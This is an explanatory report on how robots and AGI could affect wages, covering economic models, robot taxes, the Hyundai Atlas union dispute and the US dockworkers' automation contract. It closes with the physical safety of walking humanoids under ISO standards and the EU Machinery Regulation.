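Berg and colleagues also modeled a version in which robots replace less skilled workers and make skilled ones more productive. Less skilled workers' pay falls by 26% to 56% in the long run, and skilled workers' pay rises by 56% to 157%. This version might describe a world with capable robots but no AGI. If AI could also do the skilled work, skilled workers might not gain either.

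With perfect substitution, pay settles permanently at 13.4% below its starting level, while capitalists' income grows without limit. The wage is again at the rental limit, which is the robot's rent divided by its productivity. Robots become about 66% more productive, which on its own would cut pay by 40%, but high returns on capital raise their rent by about 44% and offset much of the fall.

A drop from $30 to $3.62 is much larger because Binder's $30,000 robot would cost about an eighth as much as a worker from the beginning, while robots in the IMF model cost about the same as workers before they improve.

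### Restrepo's argument that total wages would not fall

Pascual Restrepo, the Yale economist who co-wrote the American study of industrial robots, is more optimistic about pay. In *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), he models an economy in which AI can do any work if it has enough computing power, and he counts the energy that machines need for physical work as part of that computing power. He has sat on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic since May 2025.

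Here too, a worker's pay can't exceed the value of the computing needed to replace them. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes computing that could otherwise produce $5 worth of goods, that person can't earn more than $5 an hour. But Restrepo also proves that, under his assumptions, workers' total wages never fall below their level before AGI.

In his proof, he imagines a zone without AI, where a group of workers produces things exactly as people did before AI. Their output would be worth as much as their old wages. If workers outside the zone were adding less than that, moving people into the zone would increase the economy's output. Since people in competitive markets already work where they add most, pay outside the zone can't be lower than the old wage.

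Workers in the IMF model could not retreat in this way because they would need to rent buildings and machines, which robots have made more expensive. Restrepo's proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, so his workers don't have to rent anything. He accepts that the proof fails if the zone has to compete with AI for another scarce resource, such as land, though he expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy. A real zone would need land, power and machinery from its first day, so his guarantee seems unreliable, at least until those supplies grow.

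The guarantee also covers only the total, and some people would lose a lot. Workers who do the last essential task that AI can't manage earn extra because they are scarce, and they lose that premium once AI can do the task. Their pay drops suddenly if software was the obstacle, but changes gradually if the task requires machines that take time to accumulate. A shortage of robot bodies would therefore give manual workers more time to adjust than office workers might get.

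In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls to zero because computing power keeps growing while the number of people doesn't. If half of all workers stopped working, today's economy would collapse, but the AGI economy in his model would hardly change.

### A smaller share is not always less pay

Labour's share of income can fall sharply while pay rises. Suppose an economy produces $100 and workers receive $60 of it. If output grows to $1,000 and workers receive $100, their share falls from 60% to 10%, but their pay rises by two-thirds. If output only doubles and workers receive $40, their share falls less, to 20%, but their pay falls by a third.

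The models that Trammell and Korinek review include both kinds of outcome.

| Assumptions | Growth | Labour's share | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines replace people easily but not perfectly, and keep improving | Accelerates without limit | Falls to zero | Rises ever faster |
| Machines replace people perfectly and keep improving | Accelerates without limit | Falls to zero | Stagnates at a low level |
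| As above, but production also needs a fixed amount of land | Permanently faster | Falls to zero | Falls to zero |
| Perfect replacement, and land is very hard to do without | No lasting change | Falls to zero | Falls to zero |
| Robots can make goods, but building robots still needs people | One-off rise in output | Stays above zero | Settles at a constant level |

Pay depends heavily on whether machines can replace people "easily" or "perfectly". If people remain even slightly different from machines, a growing stock of machines keeps making each person more valuable, and pay eventually soars. In the IMF model, pay also soars eventually, but the wait could be very long. In the last row, people keep their bargaining position because robot factories can't do without them, which resembles the "weak links" objection to explosive growth.

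If robots multiply while the supply of land stays fixed, wages fall because each worker has less land to work with. Suppose output on a fixed area grows with the square root of the labour used, whether human or robotic. If robots increase labour a hundredfold, output rises only tenfold, so each extra hour of work adds a tenth as much as before, while landowners gain. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, economic growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year once robots become cheap enough to use as workers, but wages still fall towards zero.

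It is uncertain how soon land would matter. Binder finds that minerals would barely slow the first few doublings of output, but land in popular cities is already scarce. In the abstract of their revised review, Trammell and Korinek conclude only that wages "may rise or fall", depending on factors that include natural resources, returns to scale and the direction of technical change.

### Would cheaper goods make up for lower pay?

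A worker whose wage fell by 88%, to $3.62 an hour, could live as well as before if prices fell by the same percentage. But robots would not make everything cheaper. Suppose a household spends 60% of its budget on things that become 95% cheaper and 40% on rent, which stays the same. Purchases that used to cost $100 would now cost $43, but earnings would have fallen from $100 to $12, so the household could afford only 28% of what it used to buy.

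If robot labour made all goods cheaper to produce, including robots themselves, the limit on wages would fall along with prices. Workers would gain only if the things they buy fell in price faster than robots did.

Caselli and Manning (2019) make a stronger case for optimism in *Robot Arithmetic*. They show that, under assumptions they consider plausible, new technology raises average wages if investment goods, such as machines, become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Measured prices have moved this way. The result makes sense for machines that help workers without replacing them. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that the result requires that competition between firms not weaken, and that some groups of workers may lose even if the average wage rises.

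The optimistic result could fail in the IMF's perfect-substitution case, where returns on capital never fall back to their old level, so capitalists keep gains that would otherwise go to workers. Caselli and Manning's argument is therefore more convincing for robots that do part of the work than for robots that can do all of it.

### Work that people want people to do

Some customers might refuse a robot even if it did the job perfectly. Restrepo expects people to keep some work in hospitality, live performance and entertainment, because an economy can grow without more of this work and machines might be an expensive way to do it. But he thinks enough computing can make up for a missing "human touch". He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI with the skills of the world's best therapists were always available.

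That argument is persuasive where people mainly want a result, such as a cure, but much less so for a football match or a school concert, where the audience came to see people. No robot is a perfect substitute there, so the cost of renting one does not limit pay.

Jobs that stay with people help workers in general only if customers spend enough on them. Suppose workers earn 60% of national income today, and robots then take over everything except personal services, which receive 10% of all spending. Output would have to grow sixfold for average pay to break even, because 10% of the new income would then equal 60% of the old. Average pay would fall by a third if output only quadrupled, and rise by two-thirds if output grew tenfold.

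Berg and colleagues tested a similar idea by adding a sector where robots can't do the work, with jobs such as home nursing and yoga teaching. Adding this sector did little for less skilled workers, because people who lost jobs elsewhere moved into it and drove down pay there. In the few cases where everyone's pay rose, robots had improved only slightly and the gain was a few per cent. The model doesn't include customers who value human company for its own sake, so its estimate of what they would pay for it may be too low, but workers would still crowd into the sector.

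### Spreading ownership of the robots

Falling wages would do much less harm if workers also owned robots. In the IMF model, workers own nothing because they never save. According to a 2016 IMF magazine article, the owners of capital would therefore buy the extra output when workers have less to spend, and higher investment would make up for any temporary drop in consumption.

Berg and colleagues suggest taxing capital early, while returns are especially high, and using the money to buy ownership shares for workers. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and distributing its returns widely. People on a universal income would depend on a government to keep paying them, while shares would give them property of their own, though they could sell or lose it.

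The cost of compensating workers depends on how far pay falls and how much output has grown. In the IMF scenario with 20 years of low pay, payments that fully protect workers' incomes peak at 2.7% of output. These payments take up to 55% of capitalists' additional income in the first 12 years, which still leaves capitalists better off than before. If pay fell by 88%, replacing the lost pay would take about 53% of the old national income. That would be 26% of output if output had doubled, but about 5% if it had grown tenfold. Compensation would be hardest to afford in the early years.

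If returns were very high, workers would need only a small stake in robots to replace their lost wages. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year and whose pay falls from $30 to $3.62 an hour loses about $53,000 a year. At a 10% return, replacing that income takes about $530,000 of capital, or nearly 18 robots. At an 80% return, with pay at $6.01 an hour, replacing the lost income takes about $60,000, or two robots. But a person who spent the whole return every year would still own only two robots while the rest of the economy kept doubling.

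Taxing capital to pay for such stakes could slow growth, which in the IMF model comes mainly from accumulating capital. Owners might also move their money to a country with lower taxes. Spreading ownership before wages fall would avoid some of these problems, because workers could still buy stakes with savings from their pay, and stakes bought early would grow with the economy. Once pay had fallen to a few dollars an hour, most people could no longer afford a stake and would depend on the owners or the government to give them one.

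## Who decides when robots enter a workplace: Hyundai, the US ports and robot taxes

A company can usually bring robots into its workplaces whenever it likes. Two unions have recently won some say in the decision. Hyundai's car workers in South Korea got a promise of information and 500 new jobs, and dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts got a ban on full automation until 2030. Most workers could not win either concession, so some economists have asked whether governments should tax robots instead.

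### Hyundai's plan and the union's answer

In January 2026 Hyundai presented the production version of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its American subsidiary Boston Dynamics. Hyundai Motor Group (2026) plans to start using Atlas in 2028 at its plant near Savannah, Georgia, to put parts in order for assembly, and to have it assemble components by 2030. The company also wants to be able to build 30,000 robots a year by 2028. Lee (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* that about 25,000 Atlas robots will go to Hyundai and Kia production lines around the world over the next few years.

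On 22 January, the union at Hyundai's Korean plants told its members that "not a single robot" would enter without an agreement, according to Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026). The union later said it was asking for talks its contract already required. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Robot adoption to see rough road ahead* (2026) reports that, under the contract, Hyundai must notify the union as soon as it plans new machines, and a joint job security committee must then discuss the plan and reach a resolution. A labour lawyer told the newspaper that this could let the union block robots.

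In a statement quoted by The Asia Business Daily (2026), the union also argued that employing three workers at 100 million won each costs 300 million won a year, whereas a robot needs only maintenance once the company has bought it. Analysts estimate that an Atlas costs about 200 million won (roughly $130,000) and needs 14 million won of maintenance a year. If it replaced three workers, it would pay for itself in 200 / (300 − 14) = 0.7 years, or about eight months.

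But to replace three workers, Atlas would have to work at full human speed through three eight-hour shifts. At 40% of human speed, as in one of the factory trials, a robot working 18 hours a day would do 7.2 hours of human work, or 0.9 of one worker's job. The payback time would then be 200 / (90 − 14) = 2.6 years, even if nobody had to supervise the robot.

Some investors' estimates are even more generous. *Optimus joins Tesla’s line, but Atlas can’t even cross Hyundai’s plant* (Chea, 2026) quotes an analyst who estimates that an Atlas running around the clock would cost $9.40 an hour at first, and as little as $1.20 once production exceeds 30,000 robots. The lower figure comes to about $10,500 a year, but maintenance alone is currently estimated at about $9,500 a year.

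The union, which has 39,638 members, still had reason to worry about the longer term. Even at 0.9 of a worker each, 25,000 robots could do the work of 22,500 people, and at full human speed for 18 hours a day they could do the work of about 56,000.

### Strikes, a deal and a new law

President Lee Jae Myung criticised the union a week after its statement. He compared its position to the machine-breaking of the early industrial age and said that nobody could stop the "massive wagon" once it was rolling, according to The Korea Times (2026). He also called for a serious discussion of a "basic society", his term for guaranteed living standards. An official at the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions told Fortune (2026) that widespread use of robots could cut off the supply of skilled workers, since people learn a trade by doing it.

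Wage talks began in May. The union's demands included a bonus of 30% of net profit and a fixed monthly salary that would not depend on hours worked, which would also protect members' pay if robots took over some of their hours. Partial strikes followed in July. *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026), a news report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, calls the action the car industry's first stoppage over humanoids, but pay was also a major issue.

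The strikes lasted 60 hours and affected two shifts, so production lines stopped for 120 hours. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor wage talks end in tentative deal* gives an industry estimate of 55,200 cars and 2.3 trillion won in lost sales. Hyundai's own figure was just over 1 trillion won, according to Lee's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026).

Members approved a deal at the end of August, with 61.5% in favour. The union values the pay package at 40.84 million won (about $29,000) per member this year. Hyundai also agreed to share its plans for new technology openly and to hire 500 production workers in 2027 and 2028, equal to 1.3% of the union's membership. Reuters' *Hyundai Motor’s South Korean union approves wage deal* (2026) reports that the two sides will hold further talks about employment when new businesses start.

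None of the reported terms keeps Atlas out of Korean plants or guarantees existing jobs. The older clause about the job security committee presumably still applies, so the main dispute will come when Hyundai proposes a specific robot for a Korean production line.

South Korea's "Yellow Envelope" law, in force since March 2026, gives the union another way to press its case by allowing strikes over management decisions that affect working conditions. In July, after a Samsung union tried to bargain over a new chip factory, the president ordered clearer limits. Under the labour ministry's September guidance, companies don't have to bargain over adopting AI, but may have to bargain over the transfers or changes in work that follow, according to The Korea Times' *New labor rules cloud Korea's chip project, draw fire from both sides* (2026). By this logic, Hyundai could buy Atlas robots without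 bargaining, but might have to bargain over reassigning the parts sorters they replace.

Employers object that the distinction gives them little certainty, because new machines nearly always change someone's work. Unions object that the guidance weakens the law. The guidance isn't binding, so the courts will probably have to settle the question.

The union also has a reason to bargain before the robots arrive. Korean law bars companies from hiring substitutes during a lawful strike, but a lawyer quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily thinks it may not stop them from using robots instead. Strikes could therefore become less effective as more robots are installed.

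### What the dockworkers' contract bans and allows

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. About 45,000 of them went on strike for three days in October 2024 and won a 62% pay rise over six years, on condition that the union and the port employers also settled their dispute over automation, according to Fortune (2025). They settled it in January 2025. The rules below come from the *Master Contract* between the union and USMX, the port employers' association.

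| Technology | Rule until 30 September 2030 |
|---|---|
| Terminals and container-handling equipment "devoid of human interaction" | Banned |
| Remote-controlled cranes that load and unload ships | Banned |
| Automation or AI for clerical work | Banned |
| New remote-controlled cranes in the container yard | Allowed, with at least one operator per crane while the terminal serves trucks and ships at the same time |
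| Other new technology | Allowed after an agreement on staffing, or after arbitration |

The last rule lets the union delay a machine but not veto it. After an employer gives written notice, local negotiators have 120 days to agree. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute, which must otherwise go to arbitration within another 30. The arbitrator must decide within 30 days of the end of the hearing, so the whole process could take seven months or more. An employer that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day.

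The staffing rule for yard cranes removes much of the wage savings, just as a humanoid with its own full-time supervisor saves nothing. Employers still benefit because these cranes let them stack containers more densely and so handle more cargo on the same land.

In return for this and six years of labour peace, employers raised the top hourly wage from $39 to $63 in stages. According to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*, they also guaranteed jobs where they introduce semi-automated equipment, raised their pension contributions, strengthened the health plan and returned the full container royalties to the union.

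The royalties are a kind of private robot tax. Containers greatly reduced the work of loading ships, and since 1960 employers have paid $1 for each ton of containerised cargo that union members did not pack or unpack. They added a second dollar in 1971, which goes to dockworkers' health care, and a third in 1977. The first and third royalties go towards extra pay for dockworkers, and together come to $40 for a container with 20 tons of cargo.

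West Coast dockworkers had accepted automation in earlier contracts. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that autonomous trucks and cranes have entirely replaced the operators at one terminal in Long Beach. The dockworkers' union later tried to make up for those concessions but had less success, which suggests that it is easier to keep automation out than to win back jobs after the machines arrive. S&P Global reports that the union's tentative contract set the number of mechanics at automated terminals, but that local branches in Southern California failed to get more staff for some equipment at conventional ones.

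### Who can bargain and who can't

Both unions could stop work that the owners couldn't quickly replace. A single dockworkers' contract covers ports on two coasts, so a shipping line can't avoid a strike by diverting ships from Savannah to Charleston. Hyundai's union could halt several factories just as the company was preparing to launch new models.

The dockworkers have a stronger position than Hyundai's Korean workers because a harbour can't move, whereas Hyundai can introduce Atlas first in Georgia, where the Korean contract doesn't apply. In late 2023, the American car workers' union was still trying to recruit Hyundai's US workers, who had no union contract, as its leaflet *Hyundai Workers* (2023) shows. Without a contract, the Georgia workers would have no contractual right to delay a robot.

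People who have not been hired yet have even less influence. A company can keep every promise to its current staff and still shrink its workforce by not replacing those who retire. Similarly, young Germans found fewer openings in factories that adopted robots. Unions tend to put existing members first. A dockworker who started in October 2024 earned $27 an hour, while experienced colleagues earned $45, though new workers can reach the top rate after four years.

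South Korea's revised labor law may help subcontracted workers because it lets them bargain with a larger company that controls their working conditions. In September 2026, Hyundai Steel reached its first deal under the law, with unions at four subsidiaries (Ahn, 2026, *Hyundai Steel reaches first deal under revised labor law*).

### The employers' case for speed

Hyundai competes with companies that face fewer restrictions. Tesla has no company-wide union and is already trying its own humanoid, Optimus, at its Texas factory. China heavily subsidises its robot makers, and its carmakers are cutting prices. The Dong-Ilbo's *Labor resistance threatens Korea’s humanoid robot future* (2026) argues that resistance could eliminate more jobs than it saves, and that South Korea's ageing population makes robots hard to avoid.

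This is a serious argument for any factory that sells in a world market. If robots make a rival's cars cheaper, workers who kept robots out may lose their jobs to the rival's factory instead. The argument applies less to ports, because most cargo for New York has to land near New York. Expensive ports still raise prices for everyone, though.

Delay could also become costly once the robots work well. If each robot did 0.9 of a worker's job, 25,000 of them would save about 1.9 trillion won a year at Korean wages, after maintenance but not counting their purchase price. But Hyundai doesn't intend to use Atlas in production until 2028, so negotiations in 2026 need not delay deployment.

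Employers may also gain from an agreement. Susanne Bieller, general secretary of the International Federation of Robotics, an industry group, told Chea that German unions support robots and that productivity rises when staff embrace the technology. That gives employers a reason to involve workers early.

### Why a robot tax might be small and temporary

Economists usually advise governments not to tax machines, because such a tax makes production less efficient. A government can instead let companies automate, tax the people who gain and compensate those who lose. But tax offices know what people earn, not why, so if a government gives generous support to everyone on a low income, some people who could earn more will work less. A robot tax can reduce this problem by raising demand for the workers robots replace, which narrows the gap in pay before income tax applies.

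In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) model an economy in which robots replace people in routine jobs and make people in other jobs more productive. Young people can choose which kind of job to train for, but older routine workers can't switch. The best policy in the model is to tax robots while those older workers are still working. The rate is roughly 5% in the first decade, 2% in the second and under 1% in the third. It then falls to zero, because everyone still working was able to choose an occupation with robots in mind.

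The tax can end only because young people can train for jobs that are safer from automation. If robots could do all physical work and AI all desk work, no such jobs would exist, and the argument for ending the tax would be much weaker.

Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, derive a formula for the best tax rate on robots that relies on measurable effects, especially how much one more robot changes pay at different income levels. Using estimates from the American study of commuting zones, they arrive at a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. They also find that the best rate may fall as robots spread, even while inequality grows, partly because the tax then discourages a larger amount of useful investment for a similar effect on wages.

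A tax of 3.7% would add about $4,800 to the price of an Atlas. It would hardly delay adoption, since it would add only about five weeks to the 2.6-year payback time of the slow robot described above. Taxing 25,000 robots would raise about $120 million, compared with the nearly $1.2 billion that union members estimate Hyundai's 2026 pay deal is worth to them. Compensating large numbers of displaced workers would take much broader taxes, such as the taxes on capital that could pay for ownership shares.

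### Defining a robot, and keeping the factory

Any robot tax needs a definition of a robot that companies can't easily avoid. If it covered only humanoids, companies would buy fixed arms and self-driving carts instead. If it covered every programmable machine that moves, the tax would also apply to equipment that makes workers more productive without replacing them, but not to software that replaces clerks. A tax on each displaced worker would not apply to a new factory that used robots from the start, because it never had workers for them to replace.

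Companies could also respond to a robot tax by investing elsewhere. A South Korean tax would give Hyundai one more reason to put its robots in Georgia. Guerreiro and colleagues model a single closed economy, so the tax rates they calculate don't account for this. Countries could agree on a common tax, but a country that stayed out would attract factories.

No national government appears to have adopted a general robot tax. South Korea came closest in 2017, when it reduced a tax break for companies that invest in automation. In an October 2025 Senate committee report, US Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a robot tax on large corporations, but Congress has not enacted one.

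Laws that require notice have made slightly more progress. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers who announce mass layoffs whether automation contributed to them. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large American companies report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor. Both measures cover only people who lose their jobs, so they would miss a company that stops hiring. The ILA contract and Hyundai's Korean agreement require notice before a machine arrives, when workers can still negotiate over how many people will work with it.

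## Physical safety of humanoids beside people: standards and the EU Machinery Regulation

A fixed robot arm is dangerous mainly while it moves, so engineers make it safe by keeping people away from it or by stopping it. A walking robot falls over without power, so stopping it may hurt someone. The main safety standard for industrial robots doesn't cover this hazard, and the standard that will cover it is still a draft. The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, whether or not the draft is finished.

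### How factories protect people from robot arms

The oldest protection is a fence with a switch on its gate. When someone opens the gate, a circuit separate from the robot's ordinary program stops the arm. Engineers call a stop "safety-rated" if they have shown that it fails very rarely. Usually they have also shown that no single fault, such as a broken wire, can disable it. There are three kinds of stop, and they affect walking robots very differently from fixed arms.

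| Stop | What happens | Fixed arm | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | Power goes off at once | Brakes hold the joints | Falls |
| Category 1 | The machine halts under control, then power goes off | Halts, then brakes hold it | Can kneel first if its balance control still works |
| Category 2 | The machine halts and power stays on | Holds its position | Stands and keeps balancing |

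Fences take up space and prevent people from working with the robot. One alternative is speed and separation monitoring, in which scanners or cameras measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down and stops before that person can reach it. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b + c

Here *v_h* is the person's walking speed, *v_r* the robot's speed, *t_r* the system's reaction time, *t_s* the robot's stopping time and *b* the distance it travels while braking. The margin *c* allows for measurement errors and outstretched arms. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres a second and the robot arm moves at 1 metre a second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. With a margin of 0.2 metres, the minimum distance is 0.64 + 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2, or about 1.1 metres.

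The other option allows contact but limits how hard the robot can press or hit. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, gives limits for each part of the body. For most parts, the force limit for a brief impact is twice the limit for a lasting squeeze. If the body behaves like a spring of stiffness *k*, a force limit *F* corresponds to an energy of F²/2k. For the chest, with a brief-impact limit of 280 N and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, that is about 1.6 joules.

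| Body region | Lasting force | Brief impact | Energy of the impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 1.6 J |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 2.4 J |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 420 N | 2.5 J |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N | 1.9 J |

These limits are set roughly at the level where contact begins to hurt, well below the level that causes serious injury. The limit for the head is no higher for brief impacts, and designers must prevent contact with the head wherever they reasonably can.

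Robots that meet these limits tend to be light and slow. For example, an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg has to move slower than about 0.6 metres a second if it might hit a person's chest, assuming the chest has an effective mass of 40 kg. Robots that work beside people are therefore slow largely by design, and better control software wouldn't change that.

### A walking robot that loses power

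Suppose a humanoid weighs 80 kg, and its centre of mass drops 0.9 metres when it falls. The fall releases

E = mgh = 80 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 706 joules

The energy of such a fall is about 450 times the limit for the chest. A rigid pole 1.8 metres tall is a fair model of the falling robot. If the pole starts from rest at a lean of 5 degrees, it reaches the floor in about 1.3 seconds, with its top moving at 26 km an hour. Someone with their back to the robot would probably not get out of the way in time.

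Not all of this energy would reach a bystander. A person standing 0.8 metres away would be hit at shoulder height when the pole had tilted by 30 degrees. By then the centre of mass would have dropped only 12 centimetres, releasing about 95 joules, still about 60 times the chest limit. Someone kneeling near the robot to pick up a part could absorb a much larger share of the energy.

The comparison partly overstates the danger of the fall, because the limits concern pain rather than injury. An 80 kg person who faints also releases about 700 joules, and rarely kills a bystander. A falling humanoid is likely to do more harm, though, because it has metal limbs and a heavy battery, while a person is soft and often puts out a hand.

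If the robot were in the middle of a step, it would topple even with its joints locked. It is safer for the robot to kneel before the power goes off, and a lower centre of mass also reduces the energy of any later fall. However, the robot can kneel only if its motors, sensors and balance software work, and one of them may have just failed. Balancing then becomes a safety function, and its designers have to show that it is reliable enough to protect people.

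Engineers often require safety functions on robots to reach "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If the 25,000 Atlas robots that Hyundai plans each ran for 4,500 hours a year, that rate would allow up to about 110 dangerous failures a year, though most would probably hurt nobody. To demonstrate the rate by testing alone, with the usual 95% confidence, robots would have to run for 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, whereas the Figure 02 humanoids at BMW ran for just over 1,250 hours. Designers normally calculate reliability from the known failure rates of parts instead, but no such rate is known for a neural network that has learned to balance.

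Companies can also keep people at a safe distance. If a humanoid needed one second to reach a stable stop and travelled half a metre in that time, the minimum distance in the earlier example would grow from 1.1 to about 2.6 metres. That is wider than many factory aisles, so the robot would lose much of the advantage of fitting into spaces designed for people. A humanoid on a wide, heavy wheeled base can stay upright without power, which is another reason to doubt that factory robots need legs.

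### What the standards cover

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the whole installation, including the gripper, fence and surrounding machines. Humanoid Liability's web guide *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards* reports that Part 2 has absorbed ISO/TS 15066 and replaced the word "cobot" with "collaborative applications". The new term is better because safety depends on how a robot is used, and an arm that is harmless when holding a sponge may be lethal when holding a knife.

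ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around. According to a proposal for a new standard, published by the British standards body BSI, ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 for personal care robots does not apply in industry. A company can still use ISO 10218 for a humanoid's arms, but the standard doesn't cover how the robot should fall.

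The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. According to ISO, it covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. It applies only in workplaces that the public cannot freely enter. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, so it would not cover a fully teleoperated humanoid, even though such a robot can topple just as easily. A second part will cover installing the robots in a particular workplace.

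By June 2026, ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft on which national experts were still commenting. It must still pass a wider vote before ISO can publish it. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests publication in mid-2028. Novanta supplies robot parts and belongs to the working group, so its timeline is more credible than Humanoid Liability's estimate of 2027.

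Standards are not laws. The United States has no federal workplace safety regulation specifically for robots, so inspectors rely on employers' general duty to keep workplaces safe. In the European Union, a machine that follows an officially listed standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version of ISO 25785-1 as a project that began in January 2026. Until the EU lists the finished version, makers of walking robots will have to justify their own solutions.

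### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets health and safety requirements for machines sold in the EU and replaces a 2006 directive. Several requirements cover machines that act with some autonomy and have "self-evolving" behaviour, which machine learning can change. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and space. Its safety software must record data about its decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. People must also be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

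Other requirements would also matter to someone working beside a humanoid. Where relevant, the robot must communicate what it is about to do in a way its operators understand. Designers must consider the psychological stress of sharing a space with it as well as the risk of contact. A supervisor must be able to remotely stop an autonomous mobile machine or move it to a safe position, which for a walking robot would presumably be kneeling or sitting.

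In most cases the manufacturer assesses its own machine, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. According to a European Parliament summary, the regulation requires an independent assessment for six categories of machinery. Four are conventional, such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

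An independent assessor, called a notified body, can examine a sample of the design, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system or check a single machine. The annexes listed by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, set out a procedure for each.

This requirement for independent assessment applies only when machine learning ensures a safety function. It would not cover a robot that uses a neural network to grasp parts but relies on a conventional scanner and stop circuit to protect people. It would probably cover a robot that uses a learned model to detect people. A walking robot is a harder case. If it can stop safely only by balancing, and a trained network does the balancing, there is a good argument that machine learning ensures a safety function. But lawyers could argue that a network whose parameters no longer change after the sale isn't "self-evolving".

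The regulation also affects customers that retrain robots. A company takes on the manufacturer's duties if it substantially changes a machine, physically or digitally, in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee and that creates a new hazard. A factory that adapted one of Physical Intelligence's models with its own recordings could become legally responsible for the whole robot if the new behaviour made it dangerous.

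### Dates, delays and the AI Act

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The original date was 14 January, but the EU corrected a miscalculation within a week of the regulation's publication. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which lists changes up to 27 July 2026, shows no later postponement. Machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027 can remain on sale.

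According to the ETUC, the European trade union confederation, industry associations asked to delay the independent assessment of AI safety functions until at least 24 months after the European Commission's official guide settled the topic. The request suggests that manufacturers are unsure what the rules cover. The ETUC opposed it. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) separately asked to postpone the cybersecurity rules because the relevant standards would not be ready until late 2026. IBF Solutions reports that the unions answered that companies which had ignored the new rules since their announcement would ignore them for longer if given an extension.

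Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026, took machinery out of the direct reach of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The AI Act would have applied its own requirements for high-risk systems to AI that serves as a safety component in machinery, so a manufacturer might have had to satisfy two sets of rules for the same robot. VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, had campaigned for the change.

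The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that are equivalent to the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. This could leave up to 18 months, starting in January 2027, in which new robots must meet the Machinery Regulation's own requirements but not the additional AI ones. ISO 25785-1 may also be published near the end of this period, so the first large European deployments could begin before either the AI requirements or the standard is complete.

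### Deaths and injuries so far

Robots have killed few workers. Larry Layne, a researcher at the US government's workplace safety institute, found 41 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017, fewer than two a year. Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges* reports that 83% of cases involved stationary robots and that a robot struck the worker in 78%, often during maintenance. Fences do little to protect technicians when maintenance requires them to go inside.

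*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) found 77 accidents with robots in American reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022.

| Type of robot | Accidents | Injuries | Most common injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 54 | 66 | Finger amputations, fractures of the head and torso |
| Mobile | 23 | 27 | Fractures of the legs and feet |

These reports leave out many incidents. Employers have to file them only when a worker is admitted to hospital, has an amputation or loses an eye, and the federal database excludes states that run their own safety programmes. Those states include Michigan, which has car plants, and South Carolina, where BMW and Schaeffler use humanoids.

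South Korea has recorded more accidents despite having fewer workers. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, or about 34 a year. More than 95% of them were in manufacturing. But South Korea also has unusually many robots per worker, and the two countries count different kinds of injury, so the totals don't show that its manufacturers are less careful.

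Robots that share a workspace with people also cause injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* found that 75.7% of claims involved robotic arms in collaborative applications. This is surprisingly high because collaborative arms were rare in the first half of the period, so the definition of "collaborative" may have been broad. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion and similar strains rather than contact with a machine. All the claims cost a total of $8.3 million over the 20 years.

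These records can't show whether robots make workplaces more dangerous overall, because they don't count the injuries robots prevent. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* describes a study in which an extra 1.34 robots per thousand workers was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per hundred full-time American workers. If robots caused the whole difference, each one would prevent about nine injuries a year. That is implausibly many for one machine, so other changes in the places with more robots probably contributed. It is still plausible that robots reduce injuries, and this agrees with the Chinese evidence that they take over hazardous tasks.

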